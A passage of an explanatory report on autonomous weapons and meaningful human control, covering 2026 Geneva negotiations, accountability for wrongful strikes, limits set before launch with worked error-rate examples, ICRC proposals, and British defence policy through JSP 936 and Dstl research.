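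Israel objected in September 2026 that some changes are lawful and fall within limits that people have already set. It proposed ruling out only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". Israel is right that a person need not approve every course change to avoid a storm. But its wording would add little to existing law, and would let the software add a kind of target that no person had assessed, as long as the result happened to be lawful. A better dividing line is whether the change affects what the weapon may strike, or where or when it may strike.

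한겨레21 reported that the clause was missing from the final report. However, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record shortly before the group adopted that report that, in its understanding, paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The remark suggests that some limit on changes survived. Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could give the weapon a new class of target if it includes firing at whatever threatens the weapon.

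### Timers, self-destruction and return

Engineers can build in a stop that needs no message from an operator. The simplest is a timer that switches off the search after, say, an hour. It works under jamming, and the commander knows when the search will end. But it can't react to anything that happens before then, so it would not save the clinic if the van arrived in the fifth minute.

Self-destruction is meant to keep a munition that has found no target from lying armed on the ground, but it can fail. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines scattered by aircraft or artillery allow up to 10% of anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. They also require a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A munition that self-destructs in flight also drops fragments on whatever is below, which could be a street in a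 town.

Some drones return home when they lose their link, which restores a safe default because losing contact stops the attack. But many loitering munitions cannot land, a drone that returns carries a live warhead towards its own side, and an enemy who also jams satellite navigation may prevent it from finding its way. This setting also lets the enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. Armed forces want autonomy partly to keep attacking despite jamming, which gives them a strong reason not to choose this setting.

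The December draft accepted weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" ones with self-destruct or similar mechanisms, so a munition with a self-destruct timer and no communications link would satisfy it. But only a person, or a sensor that recognises the clinic, could deactivate a weapon in response to new information about the target.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose an autonomous munition hits an ambulance. An operator confirmed the settings, a commander ordered the launch, a company wrote the recognition software and a state put the weapon into service.

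To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a serious violation, the prohibited act, the required state of mind and a recognised form of participation. Boulanin and colleagues explain that this is hard because few users deliberately program a weapon to attack civilians. The more likely fault is a failure to take precautions, such as not checking who was using the road. IHL treaties give no clear basis for treating that failure by itself as a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, it can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. A state that has not written this crime into its own law may have no offence to charge the operator with.

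The commander is answerable for the decision to launch, but the same difficulty over state of mind arises. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine applies only if a subordinate commits a crime. A munition can't commit one, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one either.

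The developer is even further removed from the attack. A programmer may have finished the work years before the war, and a prosecutor would have to connect one person's choices to the strike on a particular ambulance. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the GGE's framework places few direct obligations on the companies that build these systems. A civil claim may also fail. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 *Boyle* decision protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

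The state is easier to hold responsible in principle, because it answers for its armed forces' acts and omissions and a claimant need not prove any individual's criminal intent. Boulanin and colleagues describe two likely defences. A state may call the strike an unforeseeable accident that broke no rule, or it may admit a breach and plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. The second defence fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk of it, as it arguably has if it fielded a weapon knowing that its behaviour was hard to predict. Some lawyers would make states pay for such accidents without proof of fault.

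State responsibility usually leads to compensation rather than punishment, often only after years of argument. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal responsibility, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

### A gap, or the wrong person to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. Its designers may have warned that it was unpredictable, its commander's orders did not determine which target it chose, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise holds that responsibility can be meaningful only if human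 control is meaningful.

The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that the people who launch an unpredictable weapon are responsible because they launched it, and that the state is responsible whatever they intended. This answers most of the argument. A commander who sends a weapon over a town without knowing what triggers it has acted recklessly, much like one who fires blindly into the town.

But the reply does not cover a strike in which several people were each slightly careless and nobody was reckless. The state may pay compensation, but no individual has committed a crime. This already happens without autonomous weapons. After its strike on a hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them had meant to hit a hospital. Autonomy probably widens this gap in accountability, because it divides one decision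 among more people over a longer time, and each of them can point to somebody else's part in it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, even if that operator had little control, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators received much of the early blame, even though a control room indicator had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

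In a less clear-cut case in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver was at fault and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but was the only person charged.

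An officer who approves 180 targets an hour would be in a similar position. The log lists the officer's name beside each strike but may omit the quota, the missing satellite picture or the rule that made refusal slow. Petraeus may be right that a human made the final decision at Minab, but that person may not have been able to find out about the school or reject the target. Sparrow feared that nobody would be blamed, and Elish feared that the wrong person would be. Both can happen after the same strike if the courts find no crime and the military disciplines the most junior person involved. The tracing condition partly guards against this by requiring someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, but that person also needs the authority to refuse an attack.

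### Telling authority from a formal step

Nigeria told the Geneva meeting that allowing indirect control must not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". An inspector could ask five questions to detect such involvement.

1. Is refusing as easy as approving? The inspector should time both and read the forms.
2. What happens if the person does nothing? Outside urgent defence, the attack should not go ahead.
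3. How often do people refuse, and what happens to them afterwards? If ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers have a separate 80% chance of catching each one, they should reject about eight. The chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million.
4. Does a refusal last? Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of approving a particular wrong target. If staff may resubmit it to new reviewers until someone agrees, it has a 67% chance of getting through within five attempts.
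5. Until what moment can someone stop the weapon, and has the unit tried this under jamming, with the real delays and the real chain of telephone calls?

A bad answer to the fifth question does not necessarily rule out a weapon. A shell fails that question completely, yet its crew may have chosen where and when to fire it, with full power to hold fire. A bad answer to any of the other questions means that the approval should not count as human control, regardless of who gave it. The justification for the attack would then depend on what somebody with real authority had decided earlier, including where the weapon could go, what it could hit and for how long.

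## Limits set before launch

Before launching a munition that nobody can recall, a commander can limit what it may strike, where and for how long it may search, how many attacks it may make and what surroundings it may operate in. Today's autonomous weapons depend heavily on these limits, which are called operational parameters. Most of these weapons already operate away from civilians, sometimes behind barriers. According to the ICRC, many cannot move, and almost all have a supervisor who can intervene. Without a supervisor, control over the weapon after launch depends entirely on the parameters set beforehand.

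### What the weapon may strike

Limiting the type of target reduces the risk that an object has become civilian again by the time the weapon finds it. Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while troops are sleeping there. The bridge and the hotel can lose that status quickly, and no sensor can detect an enemy's plan to cross a river. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

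Engineers enforce this limit through the target profile. A Harpy whose library holds only the signals of military radars will not attack a hotel. The limit fails when something protected matches the profile. Several armies build ambulances on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier, for example, so a profile based on the carrier's shape may also fit a medical vehicle. A tank is a military objective by nature, but its crew may be climbing out to surrender. The limit also does not protect people near the target, since a radar van is a permitted type of target even when it is next to a clinic.

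### Where, for how long and among whom

A smaller search area usually contains fewer objects that the software could misclassify, and staff can learn more about each of them. The range of a gun bolted to a ship sets its boundary. A loitering munition needs a geofence, a set of coordinates that its navigation computer compares with the munition's position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition has to estimate its position from its movements, and the error grows as it flies. False satellite signals can be worse, because the munition may be over the next town while its computer still places it inside the boundary. Size is also a poor guide to what an area contains, since a motorway service station may have more lorries than ten square kilometres of farmland.

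A time limit restricts how much the scene can change after the commander has assessed it. A 1907 treaty set such a limit for unanchored naval mines, which had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. A timer is easy to build, but it may start too late. If drone pictures are 40 minutes old at launch, the munition takes 20 minutes to reach the area, and the timer then allows an hour of searching, the last possible strike would rely on information that is two hours old.

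At the Geneva meeting in September 2026, the American delegation objected to a requirement that people be able to deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", according to the United Nations transcript. It argued that IHL sets no abstract limits on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed instead that states deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. The idea comes from the CCW's rules on mines. It is a poor substitute for a time limit because destroying enemy radars may serve a military purpose for months, while information about who lives next to them may be out of date within a day.

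Restricting a weapon to places without civilians reduces both wrong matches and the harm that correct ones cause. At sea, a captain can wait for open water. On land, armed forces have to rely on fences, guards, warnings and evacuation. Some people cannot leave, others return to feed their animals, and those who stay despite a warning are still civilians. Landmines are a discouraging precedent. The CCW's 1996 rules required fencing and monitoring to keep civilians away from certain minefields. The ICRC recounts that an overwhelming majority of states found this inadequate for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. However, it is much easier to keep people out of an area for an hour than to maintain a fence around a minefield for years.

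### How many lorries the weapon will hit by mistake

Suppose a group of munitions searches for rocket launchers in a district with five civilian lorries per square kilometre. The software has a 0.1% chance of classifying any given lorry as a launcher. A search of 100 square kilometres covers 500 lorries, so the expected number of wrong matches is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

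| Area searched | Civilian lorries | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 km² | 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 km² | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 400 km² | 2,000 | 2 | 86% |

The other limits affect the same calculation. Choosing emptier surroundings reduces the number of lorries, and choosing a more distinctive type of target reduces the error rate. A longer search encounters more lorries because traffic keeps arriving. If 50 new lorries enter the 100 square kilometres every hour, a ten-hour search covers 1,000 lorries instead of 500, and the chance of at least one wrong match rises to 63%.

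A time limit can also reduce the area that a munition searches. One that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip one kilometre wide covers 100 square kilometres in an hour, which is a quarter of the area within a 400-square-kilometre boundary. Searching less area reduces the expected number of mistakes, but the commander doesn't know which quarter the munition will search, so they still need to know about the whole 400 square kilometres.

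No rule specifies what chance of a wrong match is acceptable. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. That standard rules out the largest search in the table, where the commander should expect two wrong matches, and probably the 100-square-kilometre one too. Whether it rules out a search with a 1% chance of a wrong match is debatable.

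All these percentages assume that errors are independent, so a mistake about one lorry doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. But lorries of the same model look alike and stand in the same snow, and every munition may be running the same software. Suppose the software's only fault is that it always classifies one model of water tanker as a launcher. Across 40 districts like this one there are 20,000 lorries, including 20 tankers of that model, all parked at one depot. The average error rate is still 0.1%, and a commander who searches one district without knowing where the depot is should still expect 0.5 wrong matches on average. But the chance of any wrong matches is only one in 40, or 2.5%, because they are all in the district with the depot, where there will be 20.

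New conditions can also raise the error rate for every lorry at once. If snow increases it to 1%, the expected number of wrong matches in 100 square kilometres is five, and at least one is almost certain.

### What a cap on attacks adds

A cap on attacks limits how many mistakes can follow the first, but it does not make the first less likely. The next table shows the effect of allowing at most two attacks in the 100-square-kilometre search, ignoring any real launchers.

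| | Independent errors | Tankers at one depot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 39% | 2.5% |
| Expected wrong attacks without a cap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected wrong attacks with a cap of two | 0.48 | 0.05 |

If errors are independent, the cap makes little difference because more than two mistakes are unlikely. If the errors have a common cause, the cap prevents nine-tenths of the expected harm. A cap therefore mainly protects against a fault that affects many objects in the same way. Testers can easily miss such a fault if the test range has no tankers.

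Some weapons have a built-in cap, such as the Harpy, which can attack only once because the attack destroys it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly exempts weapons from its ban if they release fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object, and meet several other conditions. But a cap on each munition does not limit the whole attack. If a commander launches 50 single-use munitions with the tanker fault, they can still destroy all 20 tankers even though each attacks only once. To prevent that, the munitions have to share a count of their attacks, or the commander has to launch them a few at a time.

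In Geneva, Norway proposed a more useful version of the cap, under which the weapon would need a new authorisation from a person after a certain number of engagements. This would help only if that person could find out what the first strikes had hit. Norway and Nigeria asked the chair to restore the December 2025 draft's reference to the number of engagements, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

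### Control over effects

These limits are central to the ICRC's view that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. A commander who knows what will trigger the munition can anticipate its effects. The target profile and search area direct them, and the timer and cap limit them. On this view, people who have chosen the limits well can remain in control during an hour when nobody watches the weapon.

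The ICRC's interpretation of "attack" makes this stricter than it may sound. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, and holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to the CCW's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Someone who activates a weapon that may strike twice therefore starts two attacks, and must be satisfied that both will be lawful before the weapon has selected either target.

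How tight the limits must be remains open. China's delegation wanted to remove duration and geographical scope from the draft's list of measures, arguing that different battlefields call for different ways of complying with the law. The ICRC pointed out that the list sets no maximum area or time, which weakens the objection. But without a maximum, a state could authorise a month-long search of 10,000 square kilometres and still say that it had set limits.

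Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposes a more demanding test, which would require users to limit how long and over what area a weapon operates enough to apply the existing legal rules meaningfully. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles can pass this test because their operators know what triggers them and control where and for how long they run. In harder cases, the answer depends on details that no general rule can supply. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* gives governments 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air for working through such details, with legal questions for each but, by design, no answers.

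### The ICRC's proposals of August 2026

The ICRC thinks limits are not enough for some weapons. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) says it aims to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. In its August working paper, it accepted the Geneva draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. It wanted to keep the prohibition on using weapons with unforeseeable effects, which Israel opposed, and proposed two additions.

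One proposed limit would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a rule that earlier drafts had contained. The other would prohibit developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. Because the prohibition depends on what triggers the weapon, a munition that detects tanks would remain legal even though tanks have crews. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty similarly bans mines designed for a person to set off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. A profile for motorcycles would be harder to classify, because almost every moving motorcycle has a person on it.

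The strongest legal reason for a separate rule about people is that the five limits do little to solve the problem of surrender. Even if a commander limits the search to one trench for one minute, a soldier there may surrender within that minute. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and the ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a request to talk. It adds that large numbers of these weapons, unable to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The working paper also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

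Armies may lawfully shell a trench even though an artillery shell can't recognise surrender either, which somewhat weakens the case for a complete ban on anti-personnel munitions. But such a munition singles out an individual, whereas an artillery crew aims at a position, and the munition's sensors may be recording that person's raised hands as it attacks. Whether this difference justifies a complete ban is partly a moral question. In a joint appeal reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line".

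Timing is another argument for a ban, because it is much harder to persuade armies to give up a weapon they already rely on. States prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them on the battlefield, and armed forces could still develop lasers for use against equipment. Israel's delegation, however, maintained in September that existing IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. The ICRC's proposals are not binding, and Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the CCW's review conference in November failed to launch treaty negotiations.

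### A decision about one attack or about a class of attacks

Supporters of advance limits argue that choosing them is a human decision about the attack, because someone has studied the enemy, chosen the type of target, drawn the boundary and accepted the remaining risk. An artillery crew does much the same when it fires at a position without seeing who has just walked into it. Finland's delegation observed that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that software on board an autonomous weapon might still be able to do so. Canada's delegation said that the necessary actions could come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances.

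Critics reply that the commander has approved a class of attacks before anyone has seen the circumstances of each one. An order covering "launchers of this type, in this area, for the next hour" would authorise a strike on a launcher in an empty quarry and on one in a school playground, even though the commander would have refused the second if asked. Sri Lanka's delegation warned that accepting "indirect" control could reduce human control to programming before the mission.

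The time between the decision and the attack is only part of the disagreement. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argued that the essential question is who determines the target, not precisely when the weapon carries out that decision. On this reasoning, planners who have picked out a particular column of tanks have already made the critical judgement, but the reasoning doesn't cover an order to attack any tank in a valley. In a further United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks drew the same distinction. A formation that the attackers themselves have identified counts as a specific group of targets. If they specify only a category and the system chooses which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the draft's description of an autonomous weapon.

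Both sides are right about some cases. A useful test is whether the commander would give the same answer for every reasonably foreseeable strike within the limits. Over empty sea, a captain would approve shooting down any missile that approaches in the next ten minutes, so one decision in advance is as good as ten separate ones. In the district with the quarry and the school, the commander's answers would differ. Redrawing the boundary to exclude the school would make the advance decision much better, but no boundary drawn beforehand can exclude a bus full of children that arrives later.

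The ICRC's position combines parts of both views. It wants users to assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, but it says that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after activation. It therefore wants supervision and a means of stopping the weapon wherever feasible, and would accept a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where they are not. So it would allow some attacks that depend on advance limits alone, but only against objects that are military objectives by nature and in places without civilians.

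The case for relying on advance limits weakens as the time between launch and strike grows. Suppose that a radar has no civilians near it when the commander checks, and that in each following hour there is a 2% chance that some will move close to it. However careful the check was, the chance that the commander's information is out of date when the weapon strikes is about 0.03% after a minute (roughly the flight time of a shell), 2% after an hour, 38% after a day and 97% after a week.

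The United States acknowledged the concern that Ireland and others had raised about long gaps, and proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". Where none is feasible, the remaining option is to shorten the search. A commander willing to accept a 5% chance that civilians have moved close to the radar would have to end the search about two and a half hours after the last check. In a busier town, where the hourly chance was 10%, the same commander would have to end it after 29 minutes.

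## The British standard and how it is applied

Under British policy, setting a weapon's limits before launch can be the only human involvement required in some attacks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a short policy paper on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". It gives two examples: a person supervising the weapon in real time, or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

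An officer who watches a Phalanx and can switch it off is supervising in real time. A commander who chooses the radar signals, search area and flying time of a munition like the Harpy is setting parameters. The ministry listed supervision and parameters as examples joined by "or", so setting parameters can be enough by itself.

The ministry's reason is speed. It gives the example of a ship attacked with hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences might have to open fire faster than a person could react. On the figures used earlier for ship defence, a sea-skimming missile travelling at 1,700 metres per second would leave the crew no time to decide. Real hypersonic missiles usually fly higher, so a ship can detect them from further away, but the crew could still have too little time to decide if the warning were short.

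Officials decide case by case how much autonomy a weapon should have and what kind of human control it needs. The ministry says these decisions will be as systematic as its legal reviews of new weapons. Its default is to combine people and machines, and it does not accept that more autonomy necessarily makes a weapon more capable.

### From understanding intent to attacking targets

The 2022 rule covers weapons that earlier British policy did not treat as autonomous. The 2011 doctrine note that alarmed Article 36 and the 2017 doctrine publication used "autonomous" only for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Higher-level intent means the purpose behind an order. Such a system, if told to keep enemy aircraft out of a valley overnight, would have to work out for itself whether to attack a radar, jam it or wait. Both documents called a system that only followed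 rules "automated", however complicated the rules were.

No weapon in service anywhere could meet the British definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry's 2017 promise that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them therefore constrained it very little. A House of Lords committee on AI pointed out in 2018 that other governments used far less demanding definitions. It recommended bringing the British definition into line with theirs, but the ministry declined.

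The 2022 sentence covers a weapon based on its functions, regardless of any capacity for understanding. A Harpy identifies, selects and attacks radars, so the sentence would cover it. It would cover the Phalanx for the same reason. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the United Kingdom operates the Phalanx.

The UK Ministry of Defence kept the old promise in an annex on lethal autonomous weapons but changed its meaning. It now calls a weapon unacceptable if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and says it has no such weapons and will not develop them. A munition that searches alone for an hour can comply with that promise if people have limited it well enough. The ministry adds the word "meaningful" elsewhere in the annex, where it opposes creating or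 using weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life and says that using them could not satisfy the basic principles of IHL.

### Five ethical principles

Another annex sets out five principles for all military AI, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action.
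- Responsibility: someone identifiable must answer for the system at every stage, and the means of human control must be clear.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must know enough about how it behaves and fails.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended harm and reduce it.
- Reliability: the system must perform as expected, and teams must keep testing it as it learns or moves to a new setting.

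The principle of responsibility comes closest to a rule about control. The ministry accepts that the level of human control over AI-enabled systems will vary, but calls "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes" essential. The principle also gives the duty holder, the named officer formally accountable for an activity that could endanger life, grounds to refuse a system. Duty holders should not accept responsibility unless they are satisfied that they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks".

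Under the principle of understanding, people may need to know when they should not use a system. The ministry concedes that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and asks instead for audits that satisfy whoever is accountable. The quality of an audit therefore depends partly on the accountable officer's standards. An officer who asks whether the software was trained or tested on tractors in snow will get a better audit than one who asks only how accurate it is.

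The ministry consulted more than 100 experts on the principles over 18 months and set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel to challenge the drafts. Its members included Richard Moyes of Article 36, who had developed the idea of meaningful human control. But the panel could only advise and had no part in writing the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

### The Lords committee and the government's reply

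In 2023 an MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. He answered by repeating the 2022 sentence, Forces News reported. He could hardly have agreed, because a weapon that people control only through its parameters isn't under direct control once it is flying.

A new House of Lords committee was then examining AI in weapons. It published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence answered it point by point in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

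The committee found that the lack of a working definition of autonomous weapons made it harder for the United Kingdom to form policy and take part in international talks. Watts had told the committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that defining them had become "increasingly politicised", because each group wanted a definition that suited its interests. The committee nevertheless proposed a definition, which would have classified a munition like the Harpy quite differently from either British version.

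| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | A munition like the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2011 and 2017 | It understands a commander's intent | Automated, not autonomous |
| British policy since 2022, "fully autonomous" | It operates without context-appropriate human involvement | Depends on how people limit it |
| Lords committee's proposal, "fully autonomous" | After activation it can find, choose and strike targets with lethal force by itself | Fully autonomous |

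The government refused to adopt any definition. With Russia fighting in Ukraine, it feared that others would treat an official British definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It also objected that the proposed wording was based only on what a weapon could do, so it might cover weapons that people never allowed to act autonomously.

That is a reasonable objection to a ban based on capability alone, but defining a type of weapon does not ban it. Unused capability also matters more than the government acknowledged. As Enemark argued, if a weapon can be switched quickly to selecting its own targets, its operators can easily give up control under pressure.

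The committee accepted that it is hard to set a minimum level of human control. Whether people have enough control depends on how complex and transparent the weapon is, how well its operator is trained, and when, where and for how long it is used. The committee asked the government to build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys, especially into how the weapon selects and attacks targets.

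The UK Ministry of Defence replied that it was already committed to "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". The government therefore presents human involvement as a means to meaningful human control rather than an alternative to it. On that reading, involvement that leaves nobody in control is never appropriate. For example, a technician who tests recognition software in a laboratory is involved in every later strike that uses it, but the test alone gives no one control over where the weapon goes.

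The government's reply is inconsistent about how firm the commitment is. In one paragraph the government says that control must always be "considered" across a system's life, while in another it speaks of "ensuring" it. "Considered" is weaker, because an official can consider control and then decide to do without it. "Ensuring" appears in the direct answer to the committee's request, so it is the better guide to what the government meant.

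The government also explained what it means by "context" and "human involvement". The context includes the purpose of an attack, the surroundings, the likely threats, the risks in the system's behaviour and the applicable rules. A fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complicated urban area. Human involvement happens wherever authorised and qualified people use their judgement "to influence, direct or limit the behaviour" of a system and its effects. This can happen years before an attack and far from the person who launches it.

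The government accepted only some of the committee's other requests. It agreed that operators need proper training before they use autonomous weapons, but not an engineer's knowledge of them. The committee also asked it to set thresholds for repeating a legal review when a weapon keeps learning after deployment. The government said that "material changes" would require a new review, but did not say how large a change had to be to count as material. It rejected the case for a new international instrument, arguing that IHL was already an effective framework. When the committee complained that the ministry had not been as open as it claimed, the government accepted that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of the ethics panel's six meetings.

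### From the sentence to a weapon in use

The reply also promised a directive to turn the 2022 policy into procedure. The ministry published it in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) gives instructions to the whole ministry and all three armed services. JSP 936 is one of several places where people decide what human involvement a weapon needs.

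| Mechanism | Who decides | When | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, with the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff | Before and throughout | The 2022 paper |
| JSP 936 | Project teams and a responsible senior officer in each main defence organisation | From first concept to retirement | The directive, but not usually the assessments |
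| Legal review | Military lawyers advise; the ministry decides whether to proceed | During development, before service and after material changes | An account of the process, but not the reviews |
| Duty holding | A named senior officer or official | Before deployment and during use | The general rules |
| Rules of engagement | Ministers approve them; commanders apply them | Before and during an operation | Very little |
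| Weapon settings | The commander or operator | Before each launch | Nothing, unless an inquiry reports |

If the army wanted a loitering munition that searches for rocket launchers, JSP 936 would require the project team to identify the ethical risks, record who is responsible for them and plan how to manage them over the munition's life. Each main defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this work, and riskier proposals need approval at a more senior level. Adding an abort link or a shorter timer costs least at this stage, before anyone has built the munition.

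Military lawyers at the UK Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the legal review. They look at the munition's normal or expected use, so they might advise that it is lawful only against vehicles in open country. The ministry says that lawyers don't review a weapon once, release it and then forget it.

The duty holder then has to accept the risk of putting the munition into service. The armed forces adopted this arrangement after a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. The inquiry found that responsibility for the aircraft's safety had become too diffuse. Naming a duty holder is a good remedy for that, but the system was developed to prevent accidents. An officer used to assessing whether a munition might explode in its crate also has to assess whether it might mistake a water tanker for a launcher.

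Rules of engagement can require more human involvement than a weapon's design does. The original version of Brimstone, a British air-launched missile, has a radar that can search for vehicles by itself within an area the crew has set. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to stay in the loop, so the Royal Air Force couldn't use it there. In 2008 the ministry ordered a modified version with an added laser seeker, which lets someone mark the individual target. The modified missile can be used with a person marking the target or with parameters chosen beforehand. The rules of engagement for the operation, which the government normally keeps secret, determine which mode a crew may use.

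Finally, a commander approves the attack and an operator enters the settings. Afterwards, staff can report what happened, investigate mistakes and correct the software. The ministry also counts this work as part of human involvement. It can't help people the strike has already hit, but it may prevent the next mistake.

Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these documents about who is supposed to decide, but will find it much harder to learn what was decided about any particular weapon, including how long it may search or what share of its alerts must be correct.

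### Research on involvement across a weapon's life

The ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, has tried to describe control in a form that designers and commanders can use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, builds on four years of work by a NATO research group. It defines control as people's ability to make informed choices in time to produce a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one. It divides control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree.

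The table applies the dimensions to a munition that searches for an hour with no data link.

| Dimension | Before launch | During the search |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | The commander can pick another weapon or none | No choices left |
| Ability to affect the weapon | The operator sets the targets, area and timer | None |
| Time to decide | Hours or days, unless the target is urgent | Of no use, because nobody can act |
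| Understanding of the situation | As good as the latest intelligence | Out of date within minutes or hours |
| Understanding of the system | Training and test results | No reports from the munition |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Good in conditions like the tests | Worse as the surroundings change |

Boardman and McNeish accept that control in advance may sometimes be the only feasible kind, because the enemy is jamming communications, the threat is too fast, the situation is too complex for people to follow, or there are too many systems for the available staff to supervise. The last reason is weaker than the others, because a force that launches 500 munitions with five supervisors has chosen that ratio and could launch fewer.

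They also say that control in advance is meaningful only if people allow beforehand for the moral, ethical and legal problems that might arise, a condition the 2022 sentence does not spell out. For the munition that hunts rocket launchers, that means deciding before launch what it should do if a bus stops beside one. If it can't detect buses, the planners have to use it where buses don't go or choose another weapon.

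Much of the paper concerns work done before anyone chooses the settings. A procurement team can require an abort function, designers can show operators how certain the software's outputs are, and trainers can teach operators where the software fails. Boardman and McNeish also recommend a culture in which staff report mistakes and losses of control. They borrow a framework from Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum that sorts such measures by who takes them (governments, the organisations using the system or engineers) and whether they come before, during or after deployment.

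The framework is useful for finding gaps. A project might have excellent laws and engineering but no way for an operator to report that the software keeps flagging ambulances. The framework is less useful for deciding whether the measures amount to control, because a project can have many of them even when nobody was able to stop a particular strike. Boardman and McNeish warn about this "nominal" control, in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little power to change anything.

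The paper states that it doesn't represent the ministry's views or its current or future policy. It therefore doesn't oblige anyone to assess a weapon against the six dimensions before using it.

### More autonomy, and one minister's remark

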